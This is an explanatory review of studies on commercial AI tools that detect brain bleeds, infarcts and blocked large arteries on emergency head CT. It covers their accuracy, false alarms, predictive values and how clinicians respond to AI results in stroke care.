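Whether AI detects a bleed depends most on the bleed's size. In *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage*, a study from Seoul, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the volume of each bleed. None of the four products missed a bleed larger than 10 millilitres, but they missed between 17% and 35% of the smaller ones. The typical missed bleed was 0.3 to 0.7 millilitres, about the size of a pea, while the typical detected one was over 15 millilitres. (The paper prints these volumes in cubic millimetres, but that would make even the large bleeds tiny, so they are given here in millilitres.) Kim and colleagues left out scans with severe movement or metal artefacts, so the products may do worse in ordinary use.

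Shape and position matter too. Pedrini and colleagues give the results in Geneva by type of bleed:

| Type of bleed | Patients | Aidoc found | Trainees found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the brain tissue only | 58 | 88% | 97% |
| Subarachnoid only | 70 | 79% | 93% |
| Subdural only | 65 | 58% | 95% |
| Epidural only (next to the skull) | 8 | 88% | 100% |
| More than one type | 130 | 98% | 98% |

A patient with several types of bleeding is easier to detect because the software needs to find only one of them. Subdural bleeds are harder to detect because they often form a thin layer against the skull or along the folds of membrane that divide the brain, which, like fresh blood, look white on CT. Aidoc missed 27 subdural bleeds, of which 19 were fresh and only 2 to 5 mm thick, most along these folds. Older bleeds are also harder to detect because old blood is darker. Aidoc found 64% of fresh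 subdural bleeds but only two of the eight chronic ones.

In the meta-analysis, average sensitivity was also lowest for subdural bleeds, at 88%. For subarachnoid bleeds it was 95%, much higher than in Geneva. These averages include experimental programs, many of them tested on the same public collection of scans, so the Geneva figures are a better guide to what a commercial product will miss in an emergency department.

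Bleeds in patients with suspected stroke may be easier for the software to detect than this table suggests. Aidoc found the bleed in 64 (94%) of the 68 Geneva patients who had bleeding on a scan ordered for suspected ischaemia. A bleed that suddenly paralyses an arm is often large, while one that follows a fall may be a thin film of blood with no symptoms. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result for qER, which found about 97% of non-traumatic bleeds among patients in a Swedish stroke register. That figure is probably a little too high, because the register would not list a patient as having a haemorrhage if nobody had recognised the bleed.

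### Misses that would change treatment

The UK audit gives the most reassuring account of missed bleeds. Pettet and colleagues examined qER, the product used at Tezpur, at a teleradiology company that reads urgent scans for 44 hospitals. The software missed 16 of 112 bleeds. Nine of the missed bleeds were subarachnoid, and eight of those nine were small or tiny. The auditing radiologists did not report any of the 16 as significant. However, they could see the software's result when they made their final judgement, and several authors worked for Qure.ai, which makes qER.

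The significance of a small bleed also depends on the treatment being considered. A 3 mm subdural bleed in a patient with a mild head injury may need only observation and a repeat scan. In a patient with a new stroke, who may have fallen when the stroke began, the same bleed is a reason to withhold thrombolysis. The auditors judged emergency scans in general, not scans from patients about to receive thrombolysis.

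Small bleeds within the brain tissue are the most worrying. One only a few millimetres across can cause weakness on one side if it damages certain nerve fibres, so the patient looks exactly like someone with a blocked artery. Aidoc missed seven of these in Geneva, all 2 to 5 mm across, and qER missed three in the UK. Five of the eight bleeds that Rapid ICH missed in Esbjerg were also within the brain tissue. Together, these 15 bleeds made up about one in five of the 77 misses in the three studies.

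A missed subarachnoid bleed can be just as dangerous in a patient who has not been injured, because the usual cause is then a burst aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. The patient needs CT angiography and often surgery or a catheter procedure, and thrombolysis could be fatal. After an injury, a trace of subarachnoid blood often needs no treatment of its own, but it still rules out thrombolysis.

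Chronic subdural bleeds can also cause stroke-like symptoms. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 bleeds that Moscow radiologists overlooked and the software found. One was a chronic subdural bleed in a 67-year-old man scanned for suspected stroke. Another patient, aged 81, had chronic bleeds on both sides and symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief episode that resembles a stroke. Two women had slight bleeding into an infarct. A doctor who overlooked any of these bleeds might have prescribed drugs that make bleeding worse.

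Other missed bleeds would change little. A patient who arrives too late for thrombolysis, or whose symptoms are too mild for it, can wait for the radiologist to find a small bleed. Missing a small bleed also matters little if the software detects a larger one in the same patient, because the larger one already rules out thrombolysis.

### What the software mistakes for blood

False alarms mostly come from things other than blood that look white on CT. In Geneva, thickened membranes caused 35 of Aidoc's 101 false alarms, dense tumours and image artefacts caused 16 each, and calcium deposits and blood vessels caused 10 each. Surgical material caused some of the rest. In Esbjerg, 58 of the 203 false alarms came from calcium in the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces the brain's fluid. Such deposits are common and harmless in older people.

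The causes of false alarms differ between products. In Stockholm, 85 of product A's 110 false marks were on the membrane between the two halves of the brain or a nearby vein. The experts could find no explanation for 17 of product B's marks. In the UK audit, patient movement caused 21 of qER's 69 false alarms, more than any other factor. Its manufacturer warns that movement, metal implants and earlier surgery can make the results inaccurate.

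Contrast dye that remains in the brain after stroke treatment can look like fresh blood on a plain CT (*Assessment of commercially available artificial intelligence software for differentiating hemorrhage from contrast*, 2025). A positive result for bleeding on a repeat scan after thrombectomy therefore needs a specialist's opinion.

Radiologists can dismiss many of these alarms at a glance. A doctor who can't recognise a calcified choroid plexus may have to wait for a radiologist, and a patient with an ischaemic stroke then loses the time the software was supposed to save. Among Geneva patients with suspected ischaemia, 37 of Aidoc's 101 alerts were false.

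### The same software in two groups of patients

At Tezpur, Chiramal and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.99 for bleeding. Suppose that software with these figures reads 1,000 scans, first from a group in which 18% of patients are bleeding, as among all patients scanned at Tezpur, and then from one in which 43% are, as among its stroke patients:

| | 18% bleeding | 43% bleeding |
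|---|---|---|
| Patients with bleeding | 180 | 430 |
| Bleeds flagged | 160 | 383 |
| Bleeds missed | 20 | 47 |
| Patients without bleeding | 820 | 570 |
| False alarms | 8 | 6 |
| Correct "no finding" results | 812 | 564 |
| Negative predictive value | 97.6% | 92.3% |
| Bleeding among patients with "no finding" | 1 in 42 | 1 in 13 |

A "no finding" result is about three times as likely to be wrong in the second group, although the software is equally accurate in both. If a supplier quotes a negative predictive value from general emergency scans, where often only 5% to 15% of patients are bleeding, the software will look safer than it would be in a stroke unit in Assam.

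The 47 missed bleeds are an estimate, and the confidence interval for sensitivity at Tezpur (83% to 93%) corresponds to between 30 and 73 misses. The number could be lower still if bleeds are easier to find in stroke patients. With the 94% sensitivity from Geneva's suspected ischaemic strokes, the software would miss about 25 bleeds and the negative predictive value would be 96%. With the 97% sensitivity from the Swedish register, it would miss 13 and the negative predictive value would be 98%.

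One Moscow product achieved something similar in practice. Of the 1,200 scans in its sample, 48% showed bleeding, and the product's "no finding" results were correct 96.9% of the time. It also wrongly flagged a quarter of the scans without bleeding. A hospital could accept that many false alarms only if a radiologist could review them quickly.

### When the doctor reads the scan too

The doctor's own reading provides a second chance to find the bleed. This works only if the doctor withholds thrombolysis when either reading suggests bleeding, until a radiologist decides whether there is a bleed. If we assume, only for this example, that the doctor alone finds 80% of bleeds, the doctor would miss 86 of the 430 in the stroke group.

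The doctor is likely to miss more than a fifth of the 47 bleeds that the software missed, because both have trouble with thin, faint and oddly placed bleeds. If their errors were independent, the doctor would find 80% of these 47 too, and miss only about nine.

Three of the studies make it possible to check how far the misses overlap. The last column shows how many bleeds both would have missed by chance if their errors were unrelated:

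| Place | Bleeds | Software missed | Radiologist missed | Both missed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm (Aidoc) | 176 | 17 | 24 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Geneva (Aidoc) | 331 | 53 | 12 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Moscow (three products) | 1,101 | 45 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 |

In Stockholm and Geneva, the overlap in missed bleeds was about three times what chance would produce. The true overlap in Stockholm may be greater, because the study could not count bleeds that both radiologists and all three programs missed. Khoruzhaya and colleagues interpret the Moscow result as complete complementarity, meaning that each side catches everything the other misses. But there were so few misses that even unrelated errors would usually have overlapped in one case or none. The Moscow radiologists could also see the software's results, so the two readings were not independent.

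Applying the threefold overlap to the 1,000 stroke patients gives a less comfortable answer than the simple calculation:

| Relation between the errors | Bleeds both miss | Bleeding among patients both clear |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 9 | 1 in 61 |
| Overlap three times as large | 28 | 1 in 21 |
| Doctor misses everything the software misses | 47 | 1 in 13 |

These figures assume that the doctor raises no extra false alarms. Even in the middle row, the software would prevent about two thirds of the doctor's misses, reducing missed bleeds from 86 to 28. The overlap for non-specialist clinicians is unknown because these studies included only radiologists and radiology trainees.

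A poor product catches a much smaller share of the bleeds that doctors miss than its overall sensitivity suggests. In Stockholm, products A and B each found more than 60% of all bleeds but, by the paper's direct count, only 3 of the 24 that the first reader missed. Aidoc found 17 of the 24. A hospital choosing software to support its doctors should therefore ask how many of their missed bleeds it catches.

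A doctor who sees the AI's "no finding" result before reading the scan may look less carefully, an effect known as automation bias. The doctor's agreement then adds little evidence that there is no bleeding. Reading the scan first keeps the two judgements separate.

AI software helps very good readers less because they miss fewer bleeds. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises a study by Savage and colleagues of 9,954 head CTs, in which radiologists found about 99% of bleeds both with and without Aidoc. Aidoc alone found 88%. Non-specialists could gain more from the software, but they are also less able to notice when it is wrong.

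Confidence scores flagged few of the bleeds that the Siemens prototype missed. Tombach and colleagues sent every result with a confidence below 60% for human review, which added 73 scans to the radiologists' work but recovered only three or four of the 20 missed bleeds. The rest had fairly high confidence scores, so a doctor who waited only when a "no finding" was uncertain would not have been warned about them.

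### Reported harm

None of these accuracy studies describes a patient who received thrombolysis because the software missed a bleed. This is weak evidence of safety, because the studies compared scan readings and did not track patients' outcomes. In Stockholm, Geneva, Seoul and Würzburg, the software's results were not used in care, so a miss could not have harmed anyone. In the UK and Moscow, radiologists had the software during routine work but still read the scans themselves.

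The Tezpur study was also too small to settle the question, because only five patients in its later period received thrombolysis. Even if one in every 21 patients cleared for the drug had been bleeding, a group of five would have had a 78% chance of including no such case.

This kind of harm is also easy to overlook. Thrombolysis sometimes causes bleeding in patients who had none before, so when a repeat scan shows blood, doctors may reasonably assume the treatment caused it. They would discover the software's error only if someone rechecked the first scan and saw that the blood was already there.

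## Detecting infarcts and blocked large arteries on a plain CT

When a scan shows no bleeding, the doctor still has to decide whether the patient has an ischaemic stroke and whether a clot is blocking a large artery. Some programs look for both on the plain CT, though the signs are fainter than those of fresh blood.

### Signs of an ischaemic stroke

Grey matter, which covers the brain's surface and forms some of its deeper structures, normally looks slightly lighter on CT than white matter. When its blood supply fails, it takes up water and darkens, and its border with white matter fades. The tissue also swells, flattening the grooves on the brain's surface. ASPECTS, the ten-region damage score, covers only the area supplied by the middle cerebral artery, so a patient with a clot at the back of the brain can have a perfect score of 10.

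A clot sometimes makes the artery look bright. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Deep Learning-Based Decision Support System to Predict Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion*, cite a study in which this sign had a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 92%. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence against a blockage. Its visibility also depends on slice thickness, and calcium in the artery wall can look much the same. Another clue is the direction of the patient's eyes, which often turn towards the damaged side of the brain. The position of the lenses on the scan shows this.

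Products combine these signs in different ways. Heuron ELVO, the program used in Incheon, calculates a probability of blockage from early tissue changes, bright arteries, eye position and old infarcts. *Multicenter Validation of Artificial Intelligence Predicting Anterior Circulation Large Vessel Occlusion* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested JLK CTL, another Korean program, which compares matching regions in the two halves of the brain and looks for a bright artery. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT for rapid identification* (Tsuji, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) describes a program developed with Fujifilm. It first maps the tissue that seems to be dying, then uses the map to search for a bright artery, so that calcium elsewhere is less likely to cause an alert.

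### Why an infarct result can mislead

*Automated ischemic stroke lesion detection on non-contrast brain CT* (Heo, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) tested an infarct detector on 458 people in South Korea, 184 of whom had an ischaemic stroke. For the reference standard, neurologists marked infarcts on the CT using an MRI taken within three hours of the CT. The software's sensitivity was 75% and its specificity 79%. It found 53% of infarcts between 0.5 and 1 millilitre and 95% of those over 30 millilitres.

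The negative predictive value was 95%, but Heo and colleagues counted only infarcts larger than 0.5 millilitres, and only 89 people had one. At least 95 of the 184 stroke patients therefore had no infarct large enough to count. A "no finding" result for one of them could count as correct even though the patient had had a stroke.

Plain CT also shows less of an infarct in the first hours. In a separate group of 603 thrombectomy patients, Heo and colleagues compared the infarct volume on the first CT with the volume on an early follow-up MRI. The correlation was 0.50 for patients scanned within three hours and 0.74 for those scanned later. A negative result from the software does not rule out ischaemic stroke and does not justify withholding thrombolysis from an eligible patient with disabling symptoms.

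A positive result can also mislead, because old infarcts stay dark permanently. A doctor who mistakes an old infarct for a new one may diagnose a stroke in someone who has had a seizure, or wrongly conclude that the stroke began too long ago for thrombolysis. It helps to look at any earlier scan and to check that the marked area could explain the symptoms. Weakness of the right arm, for example, normally comes from damage to the left side of the brain. The Tezpur study counted old damage as a correct finding, while Heo and colleagues looked only for new infarcts, so their sensitivities don't show which program is better.

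A large new infarct indicates a worse outlook. Among the 603 thrombectomy patients, whose arteries were all completely reopened, 17% of those with more than 50 millilitres of damage on the first CT recovered well, compared with 54% of the others. This does not show that patients with large infarcts would do better without treatment.

The wider literature on infarct detection is weak. Hall (2025), in *Meta-Analysis Reveals Mixed Results on Adjunctive AI for Non-Contrast CT Detection*, describes an analysis of 38 studies in which AI assistance markedly raised sensitivity for ischaemic stroke. But many of the studies had a high risk of bias and lacked tests of the software on patients from other hospitals.

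### How well software finds a blocked artery

These are the main recent studies of large vessel occlusion detection on plain CT:

| Product | Place | Patients (with a blockage) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainomix Triage Stroke | Three US centres | 612 (not reported) | 67% | 93% |
| Heuron ELVO | Incheon, South Korea | 477 (112) | 88% | 91% |
| JLK CTL | Six South Korean centres | 534 (164) | 79% | 83% |
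| Fujifilm program | Five Japanese centres, selected patients | 159 (105) | 76% | 87% |
| Fujifilm program | One Japanese centre, consecutive patients | 226 (35) | 74% | 83% |

All of these hospitals had stroke specialists. The reference standard was CT angiography or, for some patients, MR angiography. The studies counted only blockages in the anterior circulation, which the carotid arteries supply.

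The American study, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Detection of Large Vessel Occlusions on NCCT* (Rai, Al Halak and colleagues, 2025), gives a positive predictive value of 59% and a negative predictive value of 95%. Rai and colleagues describe their sample as balanced, but these values fit a group in which only about 13% of patients had a blockage. They are therefore closer to what an ordinary emergency department could expect than values from an evenly split sample would be.

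Heuron ELVO's results are the best in the table, but its test was one of the easiest. Lee and colleagues counted only blockages in the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. Few of the patients without a blockage had any kind of stroke, and more than a fifth had vertigo or dizziness. All the scans came from one hospital and one scanner manufacturer, and several authors worked for Heuron.

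JLK CTL was tested on harder cases, because all 534 patients had an ischaemic stroke or a transient ischaemic attack. When Chung and colleagues ran it on 274 people whose suspected stroke turned out to be something else, specificity rose from 83% to 90%. Old infarcts were the most common cause of false alarms, followed by calcium in the middle cerebral artery. Across hospitals, sensitivity ranged from 70% to 90% and specificity from 73% to 95%. Some of this variation is probably chance, since several hospitals contributed only about 20 blockages each. Chung and colleagues suspect that differences in how scanners measure density also contributed, which would matter to a small hospital with an older machine.

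Lee and colleagues cite results for two competing products that show the usual trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Rapid NCCT Stroke detected blockages with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 95%, while Methinks had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 71%.

The software seems to be better than radiologists at this task. Triage Stroke's sensitivity was 20.5 percentage points higher than the radiologists' average in the American study. On a sample of 65 Korean scans, JLK CTL found 77% of blockages, while two experienced radiologists found 51% and 57%, and it raised no more false alarms than either of them. The Fujifilm program flagged 18 of 30 patients whose blocked artery did not look bright to the human eye.

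Chung and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen patient with a blockage got a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen patient without one. This happened 86% of the time with the JLK CTL software, 88% with the NIHSS, which is a bedside examination, and 77% with ASPECTS. The difference between the software and the NIHSS could easily be due to chance, but the two together did better than either alone. Rai and colleagues found that adding the NIHSS to Triage Stroke raised specificity from 93% to 99% and barely changed sensitivity, which was 65% for the combination. Prabhakaran notes that many kinds of health worker can learn to use the NIHSS accurately. A hospital should therefore train its staff to use the scale whether or not it buys the software.

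### Smaller branches and the back of the brain

Accuracy also depends on which artery is blocked. Adding together the two groups of patients studied by Tsuji and colleagues gives these results:

| Blocked artery | Patients | Software found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal carotid | 38 | 26 | 68% |
| Middle cerebral, first segment | 71 | 58 | 82% |
| Middle cerebral, second segment | 27 | 18 | 67% |

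The internal carotid artery is a large vessel, but it passes through the base of the skull, where bone can hide a clot. The second segment of the middle cerebral artery consists of thinner branches, where clots are smaller. Most of the Japanese scans used 5 mm slices, in which a small bright clot can blend into the surrounding tissue.

Yesil (2026) warns in *AI Stroke Tools Miss Half of Distal Occlusions* that AI often misses blockages in small branches, but the evidence comes from CT angiography rather than plain CT. The underlying systematic review, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 31 reports covering 15,708 patients. Sensitivity was 91.6% for the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, but 52.7% for the second and third segments. If a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance of a blockage in one of these smaller branches, a negative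 result lowers it only to about 18%.

The 67% in the table above does not show that plain CT is better than angiography for small branches, because it comes from 27 patients and leaves out the third segment, where clots are even smaller. The review's evidence on small branches was also of very low certainty. Missing these clots may matter less than missing one in a main artery, because two randomised trials published in 2025, ESCAPE-MeVO and DISTAL, found that thrombectomy in medium and small arteries did not reduce disability.

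A more serious gap is that none of the plain-CT studies tested whether the software could find a clot in the basilar artery, which supplies the back of the brain. Chung and colleagues and Lee and colleagues excluded patients with strokes in this area. In the consecutive Japanese group, a basilar clot that the software did not flag would have counted as a correct negative. The NIHSS is also less useful for these strokes, because it gives little weight to symptoms such as dizziness and loss of balance. For a patient who suddenly becomes drowsy or sees double, a "no finding" result from these programs provides no information about the basilar artery.

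### One hundred suspected strokes at a referring hospital

*Impact of pre-test probability on AI-LVO detection* (Olivé-Gadea, Mayol and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 groups of patients with suspected stroke. In hospital groups that included patients of any severity, a median of 19% had a large vessel occlusion. The share was 15.5% among the consecutive Japanese patients. The table below applies each study's sensitivity and specificity to 100 hypothetical hospital patients, 15 of whom have a blockage in the front circulation. The last two rows use a Swedish study of CT angiography.

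| Test | Blockages found | Blockages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm program | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| JLK CTL | 12 | 3 | 14 |
| Triage Stroke | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Triage Stroke with the NIHSS | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Heuron ELVO | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| CT angiography read by AI | 14 | 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| CT angiography read by radiologists | 13 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

The Fujifilm row is the most realistic of the plain-CT rows because its data come from consecutive patients, including some with bleeding. If the hospital transferred everyone the program flagged, it would transfer 26 patients, 15 of whom had no blockage. It would not transfer four patients who had a blockage, or anyone with an undetected basilar clot.

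Some of those 15 patients might need the larger hospital anyway for another reason, such as bleeding. But unnecessary transfers add to the thrombectomy centre's workload, so Prabhakaran considers it essential to identify accurately the patients who are likely to have a thrombectomy.

As with bleeding, the reliability of an alert depends on how common the finding is. The Fujifilm program's alerts were correct 92% of the time among the selected Japanese patients, two thirds of whom had a blockage, but only 44% of the time among the consecutive patients. Olivé-Gadea and colleagues estimated that between one in six and just over half of the alerts from eight commercial programs would be false if a hospital or ambulance service used them on all suspected strokes. A supplier's figure from a specialised centre will therefore overstate how reliable the alerts would be at a referring hospital.

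The comparison changes if the hospital already transfers patients because their symptoms are severe. Across groups of patients whom ambulance crews had identified, using severity scales, as likely to have a large vessel occlusion, a median of 35% had one. Out of 100 such patients, the hospital would transfer 65 without a blockage. If it sent only those whom the Fujifilm program also flagged, needless transfers would fall from 65 to 11, assuming the program was equally accurate in this group. However, 9 of the 35 patients with a blockage would not be transferred. If all 9 were eligible for thrombectomy and one in three benefited, as in the best trial results, 3 would end up more disabled than if they had been transferred. A hospital with one ambulance and a six-hour drive to the centre might still consider using the program this way, but a hospital an hour away should not.

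### CT angiography as the better test

The American Heart Association (2026) strongly recommends that primary stroke centres that transfer patients for thrombectomy be able to rapidly perform and interpret CT angiography or its MRI equivalent. It makes a weaker recommendation for acute stroke-ready hospitals, which are smaller hospitals that assess patients and begin treatment before transferring them, saying only that this ability is reasonable to have. Prabhakaran explains that the smaller hospitals need to find blockages just as much, but the scans are less certain to be practical and worth their cost there.

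The Swedish study in the table gives an idea of how well software can read angiograms. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested an Aidoc program on 3,031 emergency CT angiograms from ten hospitals. The program found 64 of 69 large vessel occlusions (93%), while radiologists reported 60 (87%). In medium-sized arteries, the program found 76% of occlusions and radiologists 79%. The program raised only 11 false alarms, and in 42 examinations it found blockages that radiologists had missed. As in the Stockholm study of bleeding detectors, experts re-examined only positive or doubtful scans, so these sensitivities may be slightly too high. The program gave no valid result for 227 scans (7.5%), so a hospital would still need someone who could read them.

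A hospital with a CT scanner may be able to add angiography if it can obtain contrast dye, an injector and training for its radiographers. Lee and colleagues mention worries about contrast as one reason small hospitals don't do more angiography. To avoid a common delay, the American guideline advises hospitals not to wait for a kidney function test when they suspect a large vessel occlusion. Thrombolysis should not wait for the angiogram.

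### Where angiography is unavailable

Lee and colleagues call the software a practical alternative where angiography is unavailable, because nearly every hospital that receives strokes already does a plain CT. They don't argue that plain CT should replace angiography in choosing patients for thrombectomy. The software may also draw attention to patients with mild symptoms, for whom doctors might not order angiography. JLK CTL took less than two minutes to produce a result in an emergency department. Such products are on sale, and the US regulator cleared Methinks' plain-CT program for suspected blockages and bleeding in July 2025, according to Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears AI Software Tool for Automated Detection of LVOs* (2025).

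This argument is strongest for a hospital where the alternative is a non-specialist reading the plain scan alone. Even experienced radiologists missed nearly half of the blockages on plain CT, so the software could find patients whom nobody would otherwise have sent to a thrombectomy centre. If an alert only leads the doctor to call the centre, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a specialist's time.

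The main reason not to rely on the software is that most of the programs miss between a fifth and a third of the blockages they are designed to find. The tests also did not cover the basilar artery. Tsuji and colleagues warn that a negative result must not be used to exclude a blockage or delay angiography. The studies measured accuracy on stored scans, so they do not show that an alert gets more patients to thrombectomy. Smith and colleagues found no significant change in transfer times in a rural American network whose software included Triage Stroke.

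Little evidence also comes from the hospitals most likely to depend on plain CT. Chung and colleagues point out that clots from the heart cause a smaller share of large vessel occlusions in Asian and Black populations, which might make a program that relies on bright arteries less accurate for these patients. Their study included only Korean patients, and none of the five tests in the table took place in India or Africa.

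A program that shows its score is more useful to a hospital without angiography than one that answers only yes or no. JLK CTL gives a score from 0 to 100, and Chung and colleagues report how often patients in each range had a blockage:

| Score | Patients with a blockage |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10% |
| 11 to 20 | 23% |
| 21 to 50 | 72% |
| 51 to 100 | 92% |

With a score of 60, a doctor could ask for an ambulance while phoning the thrombectomy centre. With a score of 15, discussing the patient's symptoms with the centre first would make more sense. The percentages would be lower in an ordinary emergency department, because everyone in this group had an ischaemic stroke or a transient ischaemic attack and 31% had a blockage. But even in the lowest range, one patient in ten had a blocked artery, so a doctor would still need to phone the centre about a patient with severe symptoms and a score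 of 5.

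## What non-specialists do with the AI result

An alert affects treatment only if the doctor acts on it. Researchers examine how clinicians respond in reader studies, in which the same people interpret the same scans with and without the software, usually a few weeks apart so that they forget the cases. These are the main ones on plain head CT that included non-specialists or radiographers, the staff who operate the scanner:

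| Place and software | Non-specialists and radiographers | Other readers | Scans | Scans the software got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (qER) | 15 emergency clinicians, 5 radiographers | 10 general radiologists | 150 | 19 for bleeding, 40 for infarct |
| Japan (research program for bleeding) | 5 radiographers | 2 radiologists, without the software | 100 | 1 |
| South Korea (Heuron ELVO) | 1 emergency specialist | 1 neurosurgeon, 2 trainee neurologists | 477 | 45 |
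| South Korea (Medical Insight+, for bleeding) | 3 physicians | 3 radiologists, 3 neuroradiologists | 296 | 13 |
| Boston area (research program for infarcts) | 2 emergency physicians | 4 radiologists, 2 neurologists | 180 | Some, by design |

The errors in the last column were calculated from the published accuracy rates. All five studies come from well-staffed health systems, so none shows how doctors who always work without specialists would respond to the AI result.

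### Emergency clinicians with qER

The UK study is the most relevant to Tezpur because it used the same product. Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, recruited clinicians from four NHS trusts. They read 150 emergency scans, 71 of which showed bleeding, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with qER's results. Novak and colleagues give separate figures for each profession:

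| Readers | Bleeds found alone | Bleeds found with qER | False alarms alone | False alarms with qER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency clinicians | 80.5% | 89.4% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| Radiographers | 78.3% | 91.0% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| General radiologists | 93.9% | 95.4% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| qER without a reader | 94.4% | n/a | 19.0% | n/a |

The emergency clinicians missed about half as many bleeds with the software, and the rise in their false alarms could be due to chance. The trade-off was worse for infarcts, where their sensitivity rose from 55% to 70% but false alarms rose from 12% to 18% of scans without an infarct. Together, all 15 clinicians found about 63 more infarcts and made about 112 more false reports of one.

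Novak and colleagues conclude that emergency clinicians with AI were about as sensitive as radiologists without it, which holds for all critical abnormalities combined (88% and 89%). But the clinicians still found fewer bleeds, and they raised false alarms on 25% of the scans without a critical abnormality, compared with 9% for the radiologists. With AI, readers mostly became more willing to report an abnormality, and the study's main measure, which accounts for both missed abnormalities and false alarms, did not improve significantly.

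Everyone read alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Qure.ai supported the study and employed three of its authors.

### Results with other programs

The second study to test non-radiologist doctors on detecting bleeding, *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* (Yun, Choi and colleagues, 2023), randomly divided 296 scans into two halves. Nine readers read one half with AI and the other without, then swapped after four to five weeks. The three non-radiologist physicians improved most. With AI, the share of scans they read correctly rose from 91.9% to 95.1%, and their sensitivity rose from 92.7% to 96.1%.

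However, the three general radiologists improved almost as much, by 2.8 percentage points compared with 3.2 for the physicians. With three people in each group, this is weak evidence that non-specialists benefit more. The physicians found 93% of bleeds without AI help, far more than the British emergency clinicians did. The difference may be due as much to easier scans as to greater skill.

*Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system* (Tsukamoto, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) tested five Japanese radiographers on 100 scans. The program reduced their missed bleeds from 13 to 7 out of 250 readings and their false alarms from 16 to 6. Their overall ability to tell whether a scan showed bleeding did not improve significantly, probably because it was already high, but some became significantly better at recognising subdural bleeds and bleeds in the brain's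 fluid spaces. The program was wrong on only one scan, so the study shows almost nothing about how people respond to its mistakes.

*Enhanced physician performance when using an artificial intelligence model* (Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues, 2023) compares eight physicians' CT readings for infarcts with MRI findings. AI raised their specificity from 79% to 89% and their sensitivity from 54% to 67%, which means they still missed a third of infarcts. Emergency physicians and emergency radiologists improved most. The physicians also judged infarct size much better with AI, choosing the right size range for infarcts over 50 millilitres 74% of the time, up from 27%. This could help a small hospital describe a patient to a thrombectomy centre.

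In the Heuron ELVO study, Lee and colleagues also asked four clinicians to judge whether an artery was blocked. With AI, all four raised fewer false alarms and three found more blockages. Their agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement comes from showing all four the same AI result, and they could also agree on its errors. Lee and colleagues do not identify which reader was the emergency specialist.

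### Correct answers that became wrong

These papers mainly report totals with and without AI, which show only the net change. A reader who corrects ten mistakes and makes four new ones appears to have improved by six. The number of correct answers that became wrong is therefore unknown, but some results show that readers did make such changes.

One scan in the Korean bleeding study had a bright streak caused by the skull, which the software marked as probable blood. Three of the nine readers called it a bleed without AI, and six did with AI. The three who changed their answer were a non-radiologist physician, a radiologist and a neuroradiologist, so expertise did not fully prevent the error.

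The reverse also happened in the same study. Six readers, including all three non-radiologist physicians, missed a small bleed in the grooves on the brain's surface, and all six corrected themselves with AI. The software had given the scan a 46% probability of bleeding, and the readers could see that figure and a coloured map of the suspicious area. A product that sends alerts only above 50% would not have flagged this scan.

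A reader may also miss a finding because the software missed it. qER correctly labelled only 58% of the UK scans with bleeding inside the brain tissue. Novak and colleagues report that radiologists identified this type of bleeding 82% of the time without qER and 72% with it, a net loss of about 31 correct answers in 330 readings. The radiologists' sensitivity for bleeding of any kind rose slightly, so many of these patients probably had another bleed that the readers did report. If so, the loss would affect how the bleed was described more than the decision about thrombolysis.

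Hillis and colleagues found a similar effect with infarcts smaller than 5 millilitres, which physicians detected less often with AI than without. Their program is designed to ignore these infarcts to avoid false alarms. The physicians knew that it favoured specificity over sensitivity, but this general warning did not prevent the effect. In the Heuron ELVO study, one reader found 96 of the 112 blockages without AI and 89 with it, although that drop could be due to chance.

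### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias can lead a doctor to accept a false alert, as with the bright streak, or to stop looking because the software found nothing. The second error is more dangerous before thrombolysis. Experiments with other kinds of images measure the bias more directly, but they are only indirect evidence for head CT.

The largest effect comes from breast imaging. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The AI was simulated, and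 the researchers chose how often it was wrong, so these percentages do not predict error rates in a hospital.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false AI marks affected the reading of MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the marks and 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers' assessments did not change. The researchers had told all readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

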